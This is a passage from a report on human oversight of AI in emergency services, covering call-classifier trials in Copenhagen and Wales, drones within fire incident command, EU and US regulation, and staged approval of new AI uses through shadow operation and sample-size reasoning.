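EENA compares languages to argue that more training data improves the model. Its table lists a 42.3% reduction in missed arrests for Danish, which had 7,211 hours of training data, against 5.5% for French and 3.9% for Italian, which had under 100 hours each. But the Danish figure matches the relative fall in missed arrests from 253 to 146, while the text gives the French and Italian figures in percentage points. Measured the same way, the Danish improvement is 11.7 percentage points. More data may well help, but the mixed units in the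 table make the effect look larger than it is.

### The Welsh safety project

The Welsh Ambulance Service considered the same system but started by asking what would have to be true for its use in Wales to be acceptably safe. Sujan and colleagues planned to interview 15 to 20 people, including call operators, paramedics, IT staff and risk managers, and to develop a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They planned to test the system only in simulation. Two of the six authors worked for Corti.

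The researchers studied how staff, tasks, equipment, the room, the organisation and outside pressures affect one another. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from the same research programme and found that only the Welsh project had used a method for understanding the wider work system. Sujan and Habli had worked on that project themselves, but the lack of such a method in the other 21 is still a weakness.

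This wider view revealed problems that an accuracy score would miss. Some people in Wales call for help in Welsh, and the service receives so few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh that there may not be enough to train a model. If the system failed on every one of these calls, its average accuracy over all calls would hardly change. The developer would have to show that the system could handle them.

Data sharing was another obstacle. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes negotiations over the legal basis for sharing call data, which data the developer needed and who would control it, and recommends starting this work early. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Nigel Rees case study* reports that the project found existing arrangements insufficient for practical deployment and that the service had not deployed the system.

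The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team completed the staff interviews, used them to define the system's operating conditions and safety requirements, and began the safety case. This work is useful, but it doesn't show that the alerts would have helped Welsh patients.

The Welsh plan left the final decision, and responsibility for it, with the call operator. This could make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. If four in five alerts are wrong, she will learn to ignore some of them. If she ignores a correct one and the patient dies, the log will record that she ignored it. The service should decide beforehand what she must do when an alert appears, such as asking about breathing again, and judge her by whether she did it.

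### Systems that answer or sort calls

Research on cardiac arrest calls has grown slowly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes 59 studies. Only three concern recognising an arrest or activating the emergency response, and two of those are the Copenhagen studies. The count is incomplete because it omits a Swedish study of recorded calls that Sujan and colleagues cite as confirming the Danish accuracy results. A newer language model might well produce fewer false alerts than Copenhagen's, but a service would still have to test whether its dispatchers respond to the model's alerts.

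Many of the newer products do clerical work. *What the UKs Emergency Services Can Teach Startups About AI*, published by the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, claims that all UK ambulance calls now run through "Voice AI infrastructure", which could mean only that software transcribes or routes the calls. *AI in public services*, published by the industry association techUK, claims that automatic transcription and data entry cut call handling times by 29% and that operators felt less stressed. Neither source is an independent trial, and a shorter call is safer only if the call-taker still asks the right questions. Transcription errors can also matter, for example if "not breathing" is recorded as "now breathing".

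Training call-takers is a safer use of generative AI, because the AI's mistakes don't reach a caller in danger. *Real-World Design and Deployment* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a training system for US emergency centres, many of which lack more than 25% of the staff they need. Training one new call-taker can require up to 720 hours of individual instruction, which takes experienced colleagues away from live calls.

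Some US centres let a voice agent from Aurelian answer their non-emergency lines. It takes details of matters such as noise complaints and is meant to transfer anything urgent to a person. Some people ring the non-emergency line in a real emergency, and if the agent treats such a call as routine, a call-taker may not hear it in time. Centres therefore need to check a random sample of the calls the agent kept as well as those it transferred.

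| System | What it does without a person | What a person still decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen classifier | Displays an alert | Whether to suspect an arrest and what to send | Accuracy study and randomised trial, partly by the service's own staff |
| French and Italian versions | Would display an alert | The same | Recorded calls; report co-written by the vendor |
| Transcription and data entry | Writes in the call record | Priority and response | Industry claims |
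| Training system | Supports practice away from live calls | Whether a trainee is ready | Developers' account |
| Voice agent on a non-emergency line | Answers, and decides whether to transfer | What to do about transferred calls | Mainly company claims |

Druid AI's *Scaling Patient Access in Urgent Care* (2026) calls the vendor's work with the Welsh Ambulance Service "agentic", but a buyer can't place a product in this table from that word alone. A buyer should ask whether the software can end a call, lower its priority or send a patient elsewhere before a person has reviewed the call.

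Staff may also use tools that nobody has approved. HTN's *Welsh Ambulance Services board updates on digital KPIs, IG, and risks* (November 2025) reported that the board rated unauthorised or inappropriate use of tools such as ChatGPT a high risk. The board's concerns included data protection and the legal requirements for medical devices. If a call-taker asks a chatbot how urgent a case sounds, they add an AI component to the dispatch room that has no overseer or alert log and has not been tested.

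A model that ranks patients for the next ambulance is harder to evaluate than one that raises an alert on a single call, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down. Suppose the model ranks a man with chest pain above a woman who has fallen, and she turns out to be bleeding internally. The harm to her will be visible, but any benefit to him may not be, because nobody knows how he would have done if he had waited. A fair test has to follow everyone in the queue, including the people the model moved down. The Copenhagen trial doesn't provide this evidence because it measured only whether dispatchers recognised one condition.

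Such a ranking might help in Wales. Two experienced staff monitor all emergency calls in the country to find the few patients who need a specialist critical care team, according to EMRTS's *Algorithmic Assist*, which describes a project on how they make these decisions. They first decide which call records to examine more closely. A model could suggest records they might otherwise skip, but if they opened only those, they would no longer be checking for calls the model had missed.

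### How the EU AI Act classifies dispatch systems

Point 5(d) of the AI Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch emergency services or set their priority. These services include police, firefighters and medical aid. The point also covers systems for triaging emergency patients. The Act normally treats all these systems as high-risk. Software can fall within the category without acting by itself, so a classifier like Copenhagen's appears to be covered even though a dispatcher makes the decision.

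Article 6(3) allows exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Plain transcription might qualify. A product that also highlights symptoms and suggests a priority would be much less likely to qualify, because its purpose is to influence the decision.

A centre can also take on the developer's duties. Under Article 25, an organisation counts as the provider of a general chatbot if it changes the chatbot's intended purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system. A dispatch centre that formally set up a chatbot to rank emergency calls would probably count as its provider, and would have to design the oversight measures as well as staff them.

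A centre that buys a classifier before these obligations start in December 2027 can write its own conditions into the contract. These could include access to every alert and the right to hide alerts on a random share of calls, as Copenhagen did.

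## Autonomous drones at fires and rescues

A call centre can decide beforehand who sees an alert because a dispatcher sits at the same desk every shift. This is harder at a fire, where the first crew may work alone for ten minutes and sixty people from four organisations may be at the building an hour later. If a drone arrives while they are still getting organised, somebody has to be able to give it orders, and everyone else has to know who that is.

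### The incident command system

Fire services build this temporary organisation using the incident command system. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, the system began in the 1970s for fighting forest fires, and the US government later required it for emergencies at every level of government. In the United Kingdom, the NFCC's *Fire and Rescue Manual Volume 2 Incident Command 3rd Edition* (2023) treats an incident command system as the fire and rescue service's doctrine.

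One person, the incident commander, is in charge. The officer on the first engine usually takes the job and hands it over, with a briefing, if a more senior or better qualified officer arrives. When several organisations share responsibility, their commanders can run the incident jointly, but they must agree on one set of objectives. Everyone else reports to only one supervisor.

The system also limits the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. The usual range is three to seven, with five as a common target. A commander with four crews can supervise them all directly. With twelve crews, the commander might appoint three sector officers to supervise four crews each, so that only three people report to the commander.

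Roles are added and removed as the incident changes. A large incident may have separate sections for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The commander keeps any role that nobody else fills, so at a small incident the commander does whatever part of this work is needed.

If five drones each reported to the commander, they would fill a normal span of control by themselves. A drone officer who passes on only what matters reduces those five sources to one. However, the commander then depends on that officer's judgment about what to leave out, as the Dutch police managers depended on their intelligence officers.

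### Improvising within bounds

In 2001 Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley researchers who had studied aircraft carriers, published a study of how a fire department used the Incident Command System. They concluded that, for three reasons, the system's bureaucratic features helped the department stay flexible, even though its many roles and reporting lines make it look too rigid for an emergency.

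One reason is that people can change the structure quickly. Commanders add and remove roles, firefighters switch roles, and decisions can move to someone with the right expertise without a change in formal rank. If the plan fails, the commander can also pull everyone back and start again with a different structure.

The department also tolerated improvisation within limits. Firefighters used tools for unintended purposes, combined familiar routines in new ways and sometimes departed from a rule. They could do this as long as it served the incident's objectives and did not endanger other crews, which meant that others had to know about it.

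Finally, people worked to maintain a shared understanding of the incident. The commander followed the whole incident, each officer followed their own area in more detail, and briefings connected what they knew when someone took over.

This was an inductive study of one department, so it shows how the system can work but not how often it does. Researchers still disagree about how to organise the response to large emergencies. Groenendaal and colleagues report that some favour a temporary chain of command over all the organisations involved, while others favour coordination that leaves decisions decentralised.

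Commanders can take a middle course by setting the goal and leaving the method to the crew. A study of command in the Dutch fire service by NIPV, the country's public safety institute, discusses this approach and describes the service as moving somewhat away from strict hierarchy. The approach seems well suited to autonomous drones, since an operator can tell one to search the east side and let it choose the route. But a crew given the same order would also know, without being told, to stay clear of the ladder and report a gas cylinder, while a drone will do these things only if someone has designed it to.

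A firefighter who improvises can explain the decision at the next briefing, but if a drone is allowed to choose its own route, its officer must explain the choice.

### Trials with two Swiss fire brigades

In autumn 2022, two volunteer fire brigades in Switzerland took part in exercises with drones that appeared to fly themselves. Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) ran the exercises with 95 participants and drew on 50 interviews for *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*. A drone officer worked beside the commander and followed the drones on a screen. The drones communicated with people on the ground through lights and sound.

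The participants mostly accepted the lights. A drone could, for example, shine a beam on a casualty's location, which a firefighter could understand at a glance without taking a hand off the hose. They were more critical of the spoken messages and the screens, because these added to the information they already had to handle. A firefighter may already be listening to the radio, a colleague and the fire, and cannot postpone a spoken message the way a commander can postpone looking at a screen.

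Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, report similar reactions from their interviews with Thai firefighters and their field trials. Visual signals were generally easy to interpret, but audio added to overload. The Thai firefighters often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot. One coordinator said the drones' alerts could be ambiguous and the team waited for a pilot to confirm them before acting. Boonyard and colleagues also warn that a system may detect something unusual, such as a sudden temperature rise, without making clear that a person should take control.

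The Swiss results are seriously limited as evidence about oversight because hidden pilots flew the supposedly autonomous drones, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The firefighters were therefore reacting to human skill. The method is a sensible way to test lights and sounds before the finished drone exists, but it can't show how people respond when a trained detector marks a hot pipe as a person with high confidence, or what they do after several such errors.

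Nobody's life depended on the drone either, and the interviews recorded people's opinions of it, not whether they found casualties sooner. Two volunteer brigades may also differ from a city's full-time crews, who work together every day. The findings are best read as advice on how to communicate with firefighters, and offer little evidence that autonomous drones make fires safer.

The same research group has since tried to turn such exercises into procedures. *From Ad Hoc Pilots to Repeatable Patterns* (Katsiuba, Brander and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 patterns of working with drones, based on four field trials and 95 interviews. They include addressing bystanders and watching a site after the fire is out. Each pattern specifies the equipment, the conditions and who does what. A brigade can practise a pattern from this description, but the pattern can still fail in use.

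### Who answers for what the drone does

*Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting* (Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues, 2025), by members of this group, examines accountability through two field trials. It uses a framework by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

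The study found substantial uncertainty about where a drone belongs in the hierarchy. If the drone is a tool, the person using it should answer for what it does, as they would for a ladder. If the crew treats it as a team member, they may expect it to follow orders and blame it when it doesn't. But a drone can't answer for anything in Bovens' sense, because it suffers no consequences, so treating it as a team member leaves no person responsible.

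Direct interaction between people and drones created further problems. For example, a drone's loudspeaker might tell two firefighters to move to the back of the building, where one of them falls through a weak floor. They might have thought the message came from the commander, who might not have known the drone had sent it. The drone officer might have approved the search but not the message. In an ordinary chain of command, the firefighters could have named the person who gave the order.

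The study recommends ways to bring in autonomous drones without undermining accountability. Its findings point to two rules that fit the incident command system. First, one named officer should be responsible for each drone at any moment, and the crews should know who that is. Second, a drone should not give orders in its own name. It can illuminate a casualty or repeat a message that an officer has approved, but an instruction to move should come from someone the firefighter can question.

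*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people working with drone swarms in crises, calls for accountability by role. It also repeats Elish's warning about moral crumple zones, where people are blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. A drone officer named as accountable therefore needs the means to control the drone.

### An officer between the AI component and the commander

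The fire service in the Rotterdam area has been developing AIDA, a system with a component that finds people in drone video and classifies them as firefighters, ambulance staff or civilians. The service expects to create a new post, the Officer Digital Intelligence, who will check the output and give the dispatcher and commander the information they need. Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx discussed the plan with 40 fire service employees, mostly commanders and dispatchers, in ten sessions described in *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*.

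The participants thought the new officer would have to understand both jobs well, or the messages would arrive at the wrong moment and in the wrong language. They also wanted the officer to support the others without making decisions. This is only partly possible, because an officer who sees five boxes and mentions two has decided that the other three don't matter. Rotterdam's plan reduces this problem by letting the commander and dispatcher keep access to all the data, but a busy commander may never look at it.

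One participant worried that the system might outperform the staff and that the staff would not understand it. A follow-up paper by Mioch (2025), *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders*, lists over-reliance among the expected effects and proposes that staff train to judge the system's advice and to work without it when it fails. It also mentions that more video of incidents could lead to more post-traumatic stress among the people who watch it, an effect that accuracy tests don't measure. These are expectations about a system under development, not results from using it.

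### A possible casualty in an evacuated building

To see how these roles fit together, suppose a furniture warehouse is on fire and two employees are missing. The roof starts to sag, so the commander orders every firefighter out. During this reset, officers count their crews outside, and nobody goes back in until the commander has a new plan. Three minutes later, the drone's detector draws a box at an upstairs window.

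That box should appear only on the drone officer's screen. In the hillside search, the same drone and detector send possible sightings straight to the crews because a wasted walk does little harm. At the warehouse, a firefighter who sees the box may run back under a failing roof. An evacuation order should therefore switch off direct delivery to the crews, along with any light or loudspeaker message that could draw them towards the building.

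The drone officer tells the commander immediately that there may be a person at the window and that nobody has confirmed it. Waiting for confirmation would spare the commander an interruption, but a crew could use that time to bring a ladder to that side.

She then looks at the raw video and asks the pilot for another angle. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the heat radiation that a thermal camera detects. If the window is shut, the camera mainly shows the temperature of the glass and reflections in it, so the warm shape could be the reflection of a fire engine. If the window is open or broken, the camera can show the room, but a person there may look cooler than the wall behind them. A normal camera can help if the smoke clears for a moment.

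Other people can check the sighting without using the drone. The officer who counted the crews can confirm that no firefighter is missing, and the site manager may know where the two employees were working. Neither check can prove the room is empty. If a minute passes without a clear answer, the drone officer should report the sighting as unconfirmed, never as a false alarm.

Getting the second angle means moving the drone away from the roof edge, which it was monitoring to give crews outside warning of a collapse. The commander has to choose between the two views. If the drone had been free, the drone officer could have redirected it herself. The pilot may refuse the move or break it off for flight safety, and the flight software can back the drone away from an obstacle without anyone's approval. Other officers send their requests through the drone officer so that two people don't send the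 drone in opposite directions.

Only the commander decides how to respond to the possible casualty. The options include raising a ladder to the window, spraying water into that room, sending one crew in briefly, and not sending anyone in. Even if a sighting is confirmed, the commander still has to weigh the rescue against the risk that the roof will collapse and kill the rescuers too.

| Step | Who does it | If nobody responds | What the log keeps |
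|---|---|---|---|
| See the box | Drone officer | After 10 seconds, the commander's aide gets it | Original image, detector version and score, time seen |
| Verify it | Drone officer, pilot and the officer who counted the crews | The sighting stays unconfirmed | Other images, the crew count, what the commander heard and when |
| Redirect the drone | Drone officer if it is free, commander if it is busy | The drone continues its current task | Who asked, who agreed and which task stopped |
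| Order or refuse a rescue | Commander | The evacuation order stands | The decision, the reason and what was known at the time |

As in the hillside search, the log has to record more than the final decision. Fox (2026) reports similar advice from a vendor's paper on AI in wildfire fighting, which recommends running the AI alongside human decisions and keeping a clear operational record. The advice is sound, although the vendor has a commercial interest.

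The record should also cover what happened before take-off. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of a mapping drone that crashes on a cold day after an earthquake. A supervisor investigates and finds that the pre-flight battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator then corrects the check on every drone.

The detector in the warehouse example also cannot find anyone outside the camera's view, and the second employee may be behind a closed door. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns against making rescue depend on whether the system can detect someone. The commander should therefore ask which rooms the drone could not see into before deciding where to put the only ladder.

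### Mountain searches and wildfire alerts

The best-known operational cases mostly involve software that sorts images for people to check. In September 2024, the Italian climber Nicola Ivaldo disappeared in the mountains of Piedmont. Searches on foot and by helicopter failed to find him. The following July, mountain rescuers used what they knew about him and the terrain to choose an area, and two drones took about 2,600 pictures of it in around five hours. Software marked spots with unusual colours or shapes. The rescuers examined these, picked out a red object and sent a drone back for a closer look. The object was Ivaldo's helmet, and they recovered his body.

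One person would have needed nearly 22 hours to check all 2,600 pictures at 30 seconds each, so the software probably saved a lot of time. People chose the area, judged the marked spots and confirmed the find. The case shows that this division of work can succeed, but it is a single success, and cases in which the software marked nothing useful are less likely to make the news. A red helmet is also easier to see against rock than a grey jacket. The search did not save a life, so it provides little evidence about rescues in which an hour matters.

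California has more experience detecting wildfires with fixed cameras. The University of California, San Diego runs the ALERTCalifornia network of more than 1,000 cameras, and the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, began testing an AI component on it in 2023. The component marks possible smoke, and command centre staff check the image before they send crews. In the first two months, it detected 77 fires before anyone called emergency services. In December 2024, it marked smoke in an Orange County canyon at about two in the morning, when few people were awake to report it, and firefighters kept the fire to roughly a quarter of an acre.

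Detecting the 77 fires is a benefit, but the count leaves out the fires the component missed and the false alarms from fog and dust that staff had to reject. Emergency calls remain a separate way of finding fires the cameras miss, so the component can add to detection without anyone having to assume that no alert means no fire.

Building human approval into the software can make it harder to skip. *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026) simulates drones that monitor for wildfires and cannot issue a public warning until a person approves it. Requiring approval greatly reduced false public alerts compared with autonomous systems and added little delay. However, the simulation limited how long messages could take, and a real wildfire can destroy radio masts. A real service would have to decide what happens if the approver can't be reached while a fire is moving towards a town.

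Any AI component should also be compared with a person using the same camera. Vertical, an aviation magazine, describes how Los Angeles County firefighters used a drone's thermal images to find hidden hotspots in a building's facade and direct water onto them. A firefighter said the fire could otherwise have flared up again after they left. The account mentions no AI analysis. A service that compares its new detector with having no drone will credit the detector with what the camera and the pilot achieved.

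### When one person supervises several drones

Drones that fight fires are at an earlier stage. On 15 July 2026, CAL FIRE field-tested autonomous drones from the company Seneca. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), each drone weighs about 400 pounds and carries roughly 20 gallons of water, and a group of five can produce 500 to 1,000 gallons of foam. Nobody has yet shown what the drones would achieve at a real wildfire.

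DroneXL notes that winds severe enough to ground tankers and helicopters would ground these drones too. During the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, an unauthorised hobby drone hit a firefighting aircraft. Even an authorised drone is dangerous if the person coordinating the aircraft doesn't know where it is, so the drone officer has to report to that person about airspace and to the commander about the search.

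The basic US rule for small drones, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulations, requires pilots to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time. The FAA can waive both limits. Fire departments can also fly as public operators under a separate FAA authorisation with its own conditions.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a broader set of rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a *flight coordinator* would directly oversee the flights and intervene if needed. Neither would need a traditional pilot's certificate, because the proposal placed most of the responsibility on the organisation. For public-interest work such as supporting firefighters, an operator with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 25 drones active. The proposal doesn't authorise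 any flights, so a fire department must work under its existing permission until a final rule is in force, and then follow that rule.

European rules leave more to each country. The EU's basic aviation regulation excludes firefighting and search and rescue by public authorities unless a member state chooses to apply it. To fly beyond the pilot's sight, commercial operators generally need authorisation from a national authority, based on a risk assessment. A company that films a fire for the fire service could therefore face different rules from the fire service itself, depending on whether the flight counts as the company's operation or the fire service's.

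A single gust can set off warnings on every drone in a fleet at once, much as the blackout did with Waymo's cars, so a limit on fleet size doesn't determine how many drones one person can oversee. The service should choose that number by staging simultaneous warnings in an exercise and timing how long the operator takes to handle them. Each drone should be able to leave safely by itself while it waits for the operator.

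The proposed US roles also cover only the flight, so a coordinator can bring all four drones home safely even if their detectors have missed a casualty. Someone else has to watch the images, and the commander needs to know who that is before the first drone takes off.

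## Approving new uses without losing control

The officer at the flooded river has a drone, a crew that wants to use it, and a detector tested only on hillsides. Even after deciding who will watch the images, the officer won't know whether the detector works over water, and nobody can find that out in a few minutes. An organisation therefore needs a way to approve new uses before an emergency, and a separate rule for uses that come up during one.

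### Four ways a new use appears

Sometimes the manufacturer plans the change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Fibresolve, a model for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, together with a plan for how the model could change later. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under that plan. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it.

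Users also improvise. In 2017 New York detectives had a poor image of a man who had stolen beer, and their face recognition software found no match. One of them thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. The software worked correctly and returned people who looked like Harrelson, and the detectives arrested one of them. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law described the case in a 2019 report, *Garbage In, Garbage Out*.

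A general-purpose model can end up being used in ways its developer advised against. OpenAI warned against using its speech recognition model Whisper in high-risk settings, but the Associated Press reported in 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians used a medical transcription tool built on it. Allison Koenecke and colleagues had found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts in their tests contained invented phrases. The tool's maker had adapted the model to medical language, but the tool deleted the original recordings, so doctors couldn't check a doubtful sentence against the audio.

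Growth in scale is the easiest kind of expansion to miss, because nobody asks permission to do more of what is already approved. Waymo's confirmation requests worked during small outages but led to blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout, when many more cars needed answers. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) argues that safety targets need adjusting as use grows. It cites a European target for automated driving of one hazardous event in 10 million hours. At that rate, 100 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would cause about one such event every 33 years, while 20,000 cars would cause six a year. An approval should therefore state the largest number of vehicles, flights or calls it covers.

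### Envelopment at a Danish agency

Factories dealt with a simpler version of this problem by painting stripes on the floor. The stripes mark a robot's work envelope, the space its arm can reach. People stay out of that space while the robot is running, so the robot doesn't have to recognise them.

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes something similar being done with software at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees that runs the country's company register. *Envelopment* means restricting what a model can encounter and do, so that people can keep its behaviour within safe bounds even if they can't explain how it works. The researchers studied eight of the agency's AI projects through interviews, documents and the diaries of a doctoral student who worked there.

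One model checked whether documents were signed. An outside evaluator gave it a photo of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the toy as a signed document. The model had been trained only on pictures of documents, so its output for any other picture was unpredictable. The agency added a filter that removes other pictures before they reach the model.

Staff also found a way to rotate customers' photos of identity documents, which gave more reliable results from the software that read them. The software had performed badly on these photos, partly because it was sensitive to the angle of the picture.

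The agency rejected models that learn continuously from incoming cases by themselves. Staff instead retrain each model in deliberate steps, which takes longer but lets case workers examine what has changed. One case worker explained why old data can mislead. Many bakeries had committed fraud years earlier, but a model that kept looking for bakeries would miss businesses now committing fraud in other trades.

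The limit on outputs mattered most. The signature model only estimated whether a signature was present, and a case worker then checked the document and decided. If a company asked why the agency had rejected its form, the case worker could answer that the form was unsigned, without explaining the neural network. Case workers could also "mute" a model whose output had become useless, and the agency's developers would take it down and retrain it.

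These limits let the agency use accurate models that it couldn't fully explain, as long as a person could easily check the answer. The study describes how the agency set its limits, but not how many errors they prevented or whether they kept working over the years. It also includes little about requests for new uses, because the law had already fixed each system's purpose. Asatiani and colleagues advise looking hard for a model that people can interpret before relying on envelopment.

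### Limits for machines that move

A document stays on the screen until the case worker has read it, and the agency can usually correct a wrong rejection. A drone keeps using its battery while someone decides what to do, and if a pack hits a person, nobody can undo the harm. Muting the agency's model creates a backlog of documents, but a drone is still in the air when the model steering it is muted, so it needs another way to land.

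Checking is also harder. Anyone who looks at a page can see that a signature is missing, but an overseer who looks at an empty thermal picture can't tell whether the street is empty too. And nobody can filter outside conditions, such as fog, floating debris or a second helicopter, the way the agency filtered its pictures.

The fire service can still write an envelope for its detector. The envelope might allow only thermal images taken at night from below 60 metres, over dry ground, and only the model version on which the overseers trained. The detector may draw boxes but may not mark a sector as searched. Simple hardware can enforce the height limit, like the lock on the rescue pack's latch, but enforcing the dry-ground limit requires a person or another sensor to detect water.

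### From a crew's idea to normal operation

The table lists seven steps for a use outside the envelope, with flood search as the example. The person in the second column decides whether the proposal moves on.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the use | Head of drone operations | The task, place and scale, and what happens if the detector is wrong | If any of these is missing, the crew completes the report |
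| 2. Compare it with the operating limits | Head of drone operations | Each limit and the tests that support it | If the proposal mixes several tasks, each needs its own report |
| 3. Repeat the hazard analysis | Safety officer from outside the drone unit | Dangerous commands in a flood, with a safeguard for each | If one has no safeguard, narrow the use and return to step 2 |
| 4. Run in shadow operation | Safety officer | The detector's outputs compared with where crews found people | If it fails in a way the analysis missed, return to step 3 |
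| 5. Act with approval | Fire chief | Shadow results, and overseers' scores on planted errors from floods | If overseers miss too many errors or fall behind, return to step 4 |
| 6. Act under supervision | Fire chief | Records of what approvers corrected, and proof that they can undo a bad action in time | After any harm or near miss that nobody could undo, return to step 5 |
| 7. Widen or withdraw | Fire chief, advised by the officer who investigates incidents | All results so far, compared with searching without the detector | If the model, conditions or scale change, return to step 2 |

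Some uses, such as dropping a float to someone in the water, should never go past step 5, however well the software performs. Sending possible sightings to the crews can probably reach step 6.

The hazard analysis has to start from the new setting, because checking the old list of hazards for mistakes won't reveal hazards that the new setting introduces. On a hillside, a late sighting delays the crew. In a river, the person may have drifted 100 metres before the crew arrives, so even a correct detection box gives the wrong location within a minute or two.

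### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the component runs but its outputs affect nothing, as on the Copenhagen calls where the alerts were hidden. While the drone films the flood, people watch the raw video, and the detector's boxes go into a file that the search team can't open. Afterwards the safety officer compares the boxes with what the crews found.

Its main advantage is that the component is tested in real floods, with glare and debris, before anyone depends on it. But the comparison is reliable only if the record of where people were is accurate. If the detector and the crew both missed someone, the file will show an empty street and count the detector's "no box" as correct. The safety officer therefore has to check the record later against missing-person reports and the places where people were eventually found.

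If the detector finds a person the crew has overlooked, it would be ethically indefensible to hide the box from them for the sake of a clean test. A second officer, outside the search team, can watch the hidden boxes and alert the crew when one looks like a person in danger. The log should mark that case, because the crew was no longer searching independently of the detector.

Shadow operation can't show how overseers will behave once they see the boxes, which is why the Copenhagen researchers also needed a group with visible alerts. It works even worse for a component that steers. If a car's software would have turned left but the human driver goes straight on, the test can't show what would have happened after the left turn. For such components, much of the missing evidence has to come from simulation and closed test sites.

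### How many cases are enough

Suppose the fire chief wants to be 95% confident that a component fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If it failed in exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a run of n cases without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 independent cases without a failure are therefore enough, which takes 150 days at 20 cases a day. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases without a failure gives the highest plausible failure rate, so 300 such cases support a claim of less than 1 in 100.

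A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 cases, or nearly 240 days. Even a component that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure, so a service should expect to need the longer test.

Images from the same flood may not be independent. If the service collects 3,000 images from 30 floods, and the detector fails when the water is very cold, it will tend to succeed or fail on all the images from any one flood. The service may then have closer to 30 independent cases, which would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 10.

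A change in conditions weakens the result too. Suppose 2,700 of the clean cases involved people on dry ground and 300 involved people in water. Together they support the claim of less than 1 in 1,000 for that mixture. If heavy rain then sends every drone over water, only the 300 water cases still count, and they support a claim of only less than 1 in 100. If none of those cases was at night, the service has no direct evidence about night floods.

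Burton and McDermid argue that past data become an unreliable guide to risk as a system and its surroundings change. They recommend deciding in advance which observations should reopen the safety argument. One is people intervening more often, which may mean conditions have shifted. The organisation can respond by gathering more evidence, changing the system or narrowing its operating limits.

The count of clean cases restarts whenever the model changes, because the earlier cases tested the old version. If the supplier updates the detector every 90 days, a service that handles 20 cases a day collects at most 1,800 per version, enough to claim an error rate below 1 in 600. The service can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on old recordings. This works only if the supplier hasn't trained the new version on those recordings, so the service should withhold some of them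 from the supplier.

Collecting 3,000 cases of a rare event is impractical. A fire service that films 20 people in flood water a year would need 150 years. It can pool recordings with other services and stage tests with volunteers, but it may still have to accept a weaker claim. Sixty cases over three years without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 20. That limit is far too high for a detector used to decide which streets are empty, but it may be fine for one that only adds to the sightings made by people watching the video.

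### Change plans in the United States

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they want to improve an approved product, since each significant change can require a new application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their effect on safety. According to the FDA, changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a supplemental application.

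*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for new intended uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. Under a similar rule, the drone's supplier could improve hillside detection as planned but would need a new approval for floods.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. It found 43 plans among 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA issued final guidance for AI software only in December 2024, which may explain some of this, and some manufacturers may have no changes to plan. Dabek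 and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

By their figures, 70% of devices with a plan for telling users about changes used the label or instructions, but only 33% used a notice on the device's own screen. A radiologist or drone overseer who doesn't reread the manual could work with a changed model for months without knowing it.

### Sandboxes, real-world tests and substantial modification in Europe

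The EU's AI Act relies partly on regulatory sandboxes, where a developer builds and tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes in real conditions. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Spain was the only member state with one running, and that it hosted 12 high-risk systems. The paper also warns that uneven national resources could lead developers to pick the least demanding regulator.

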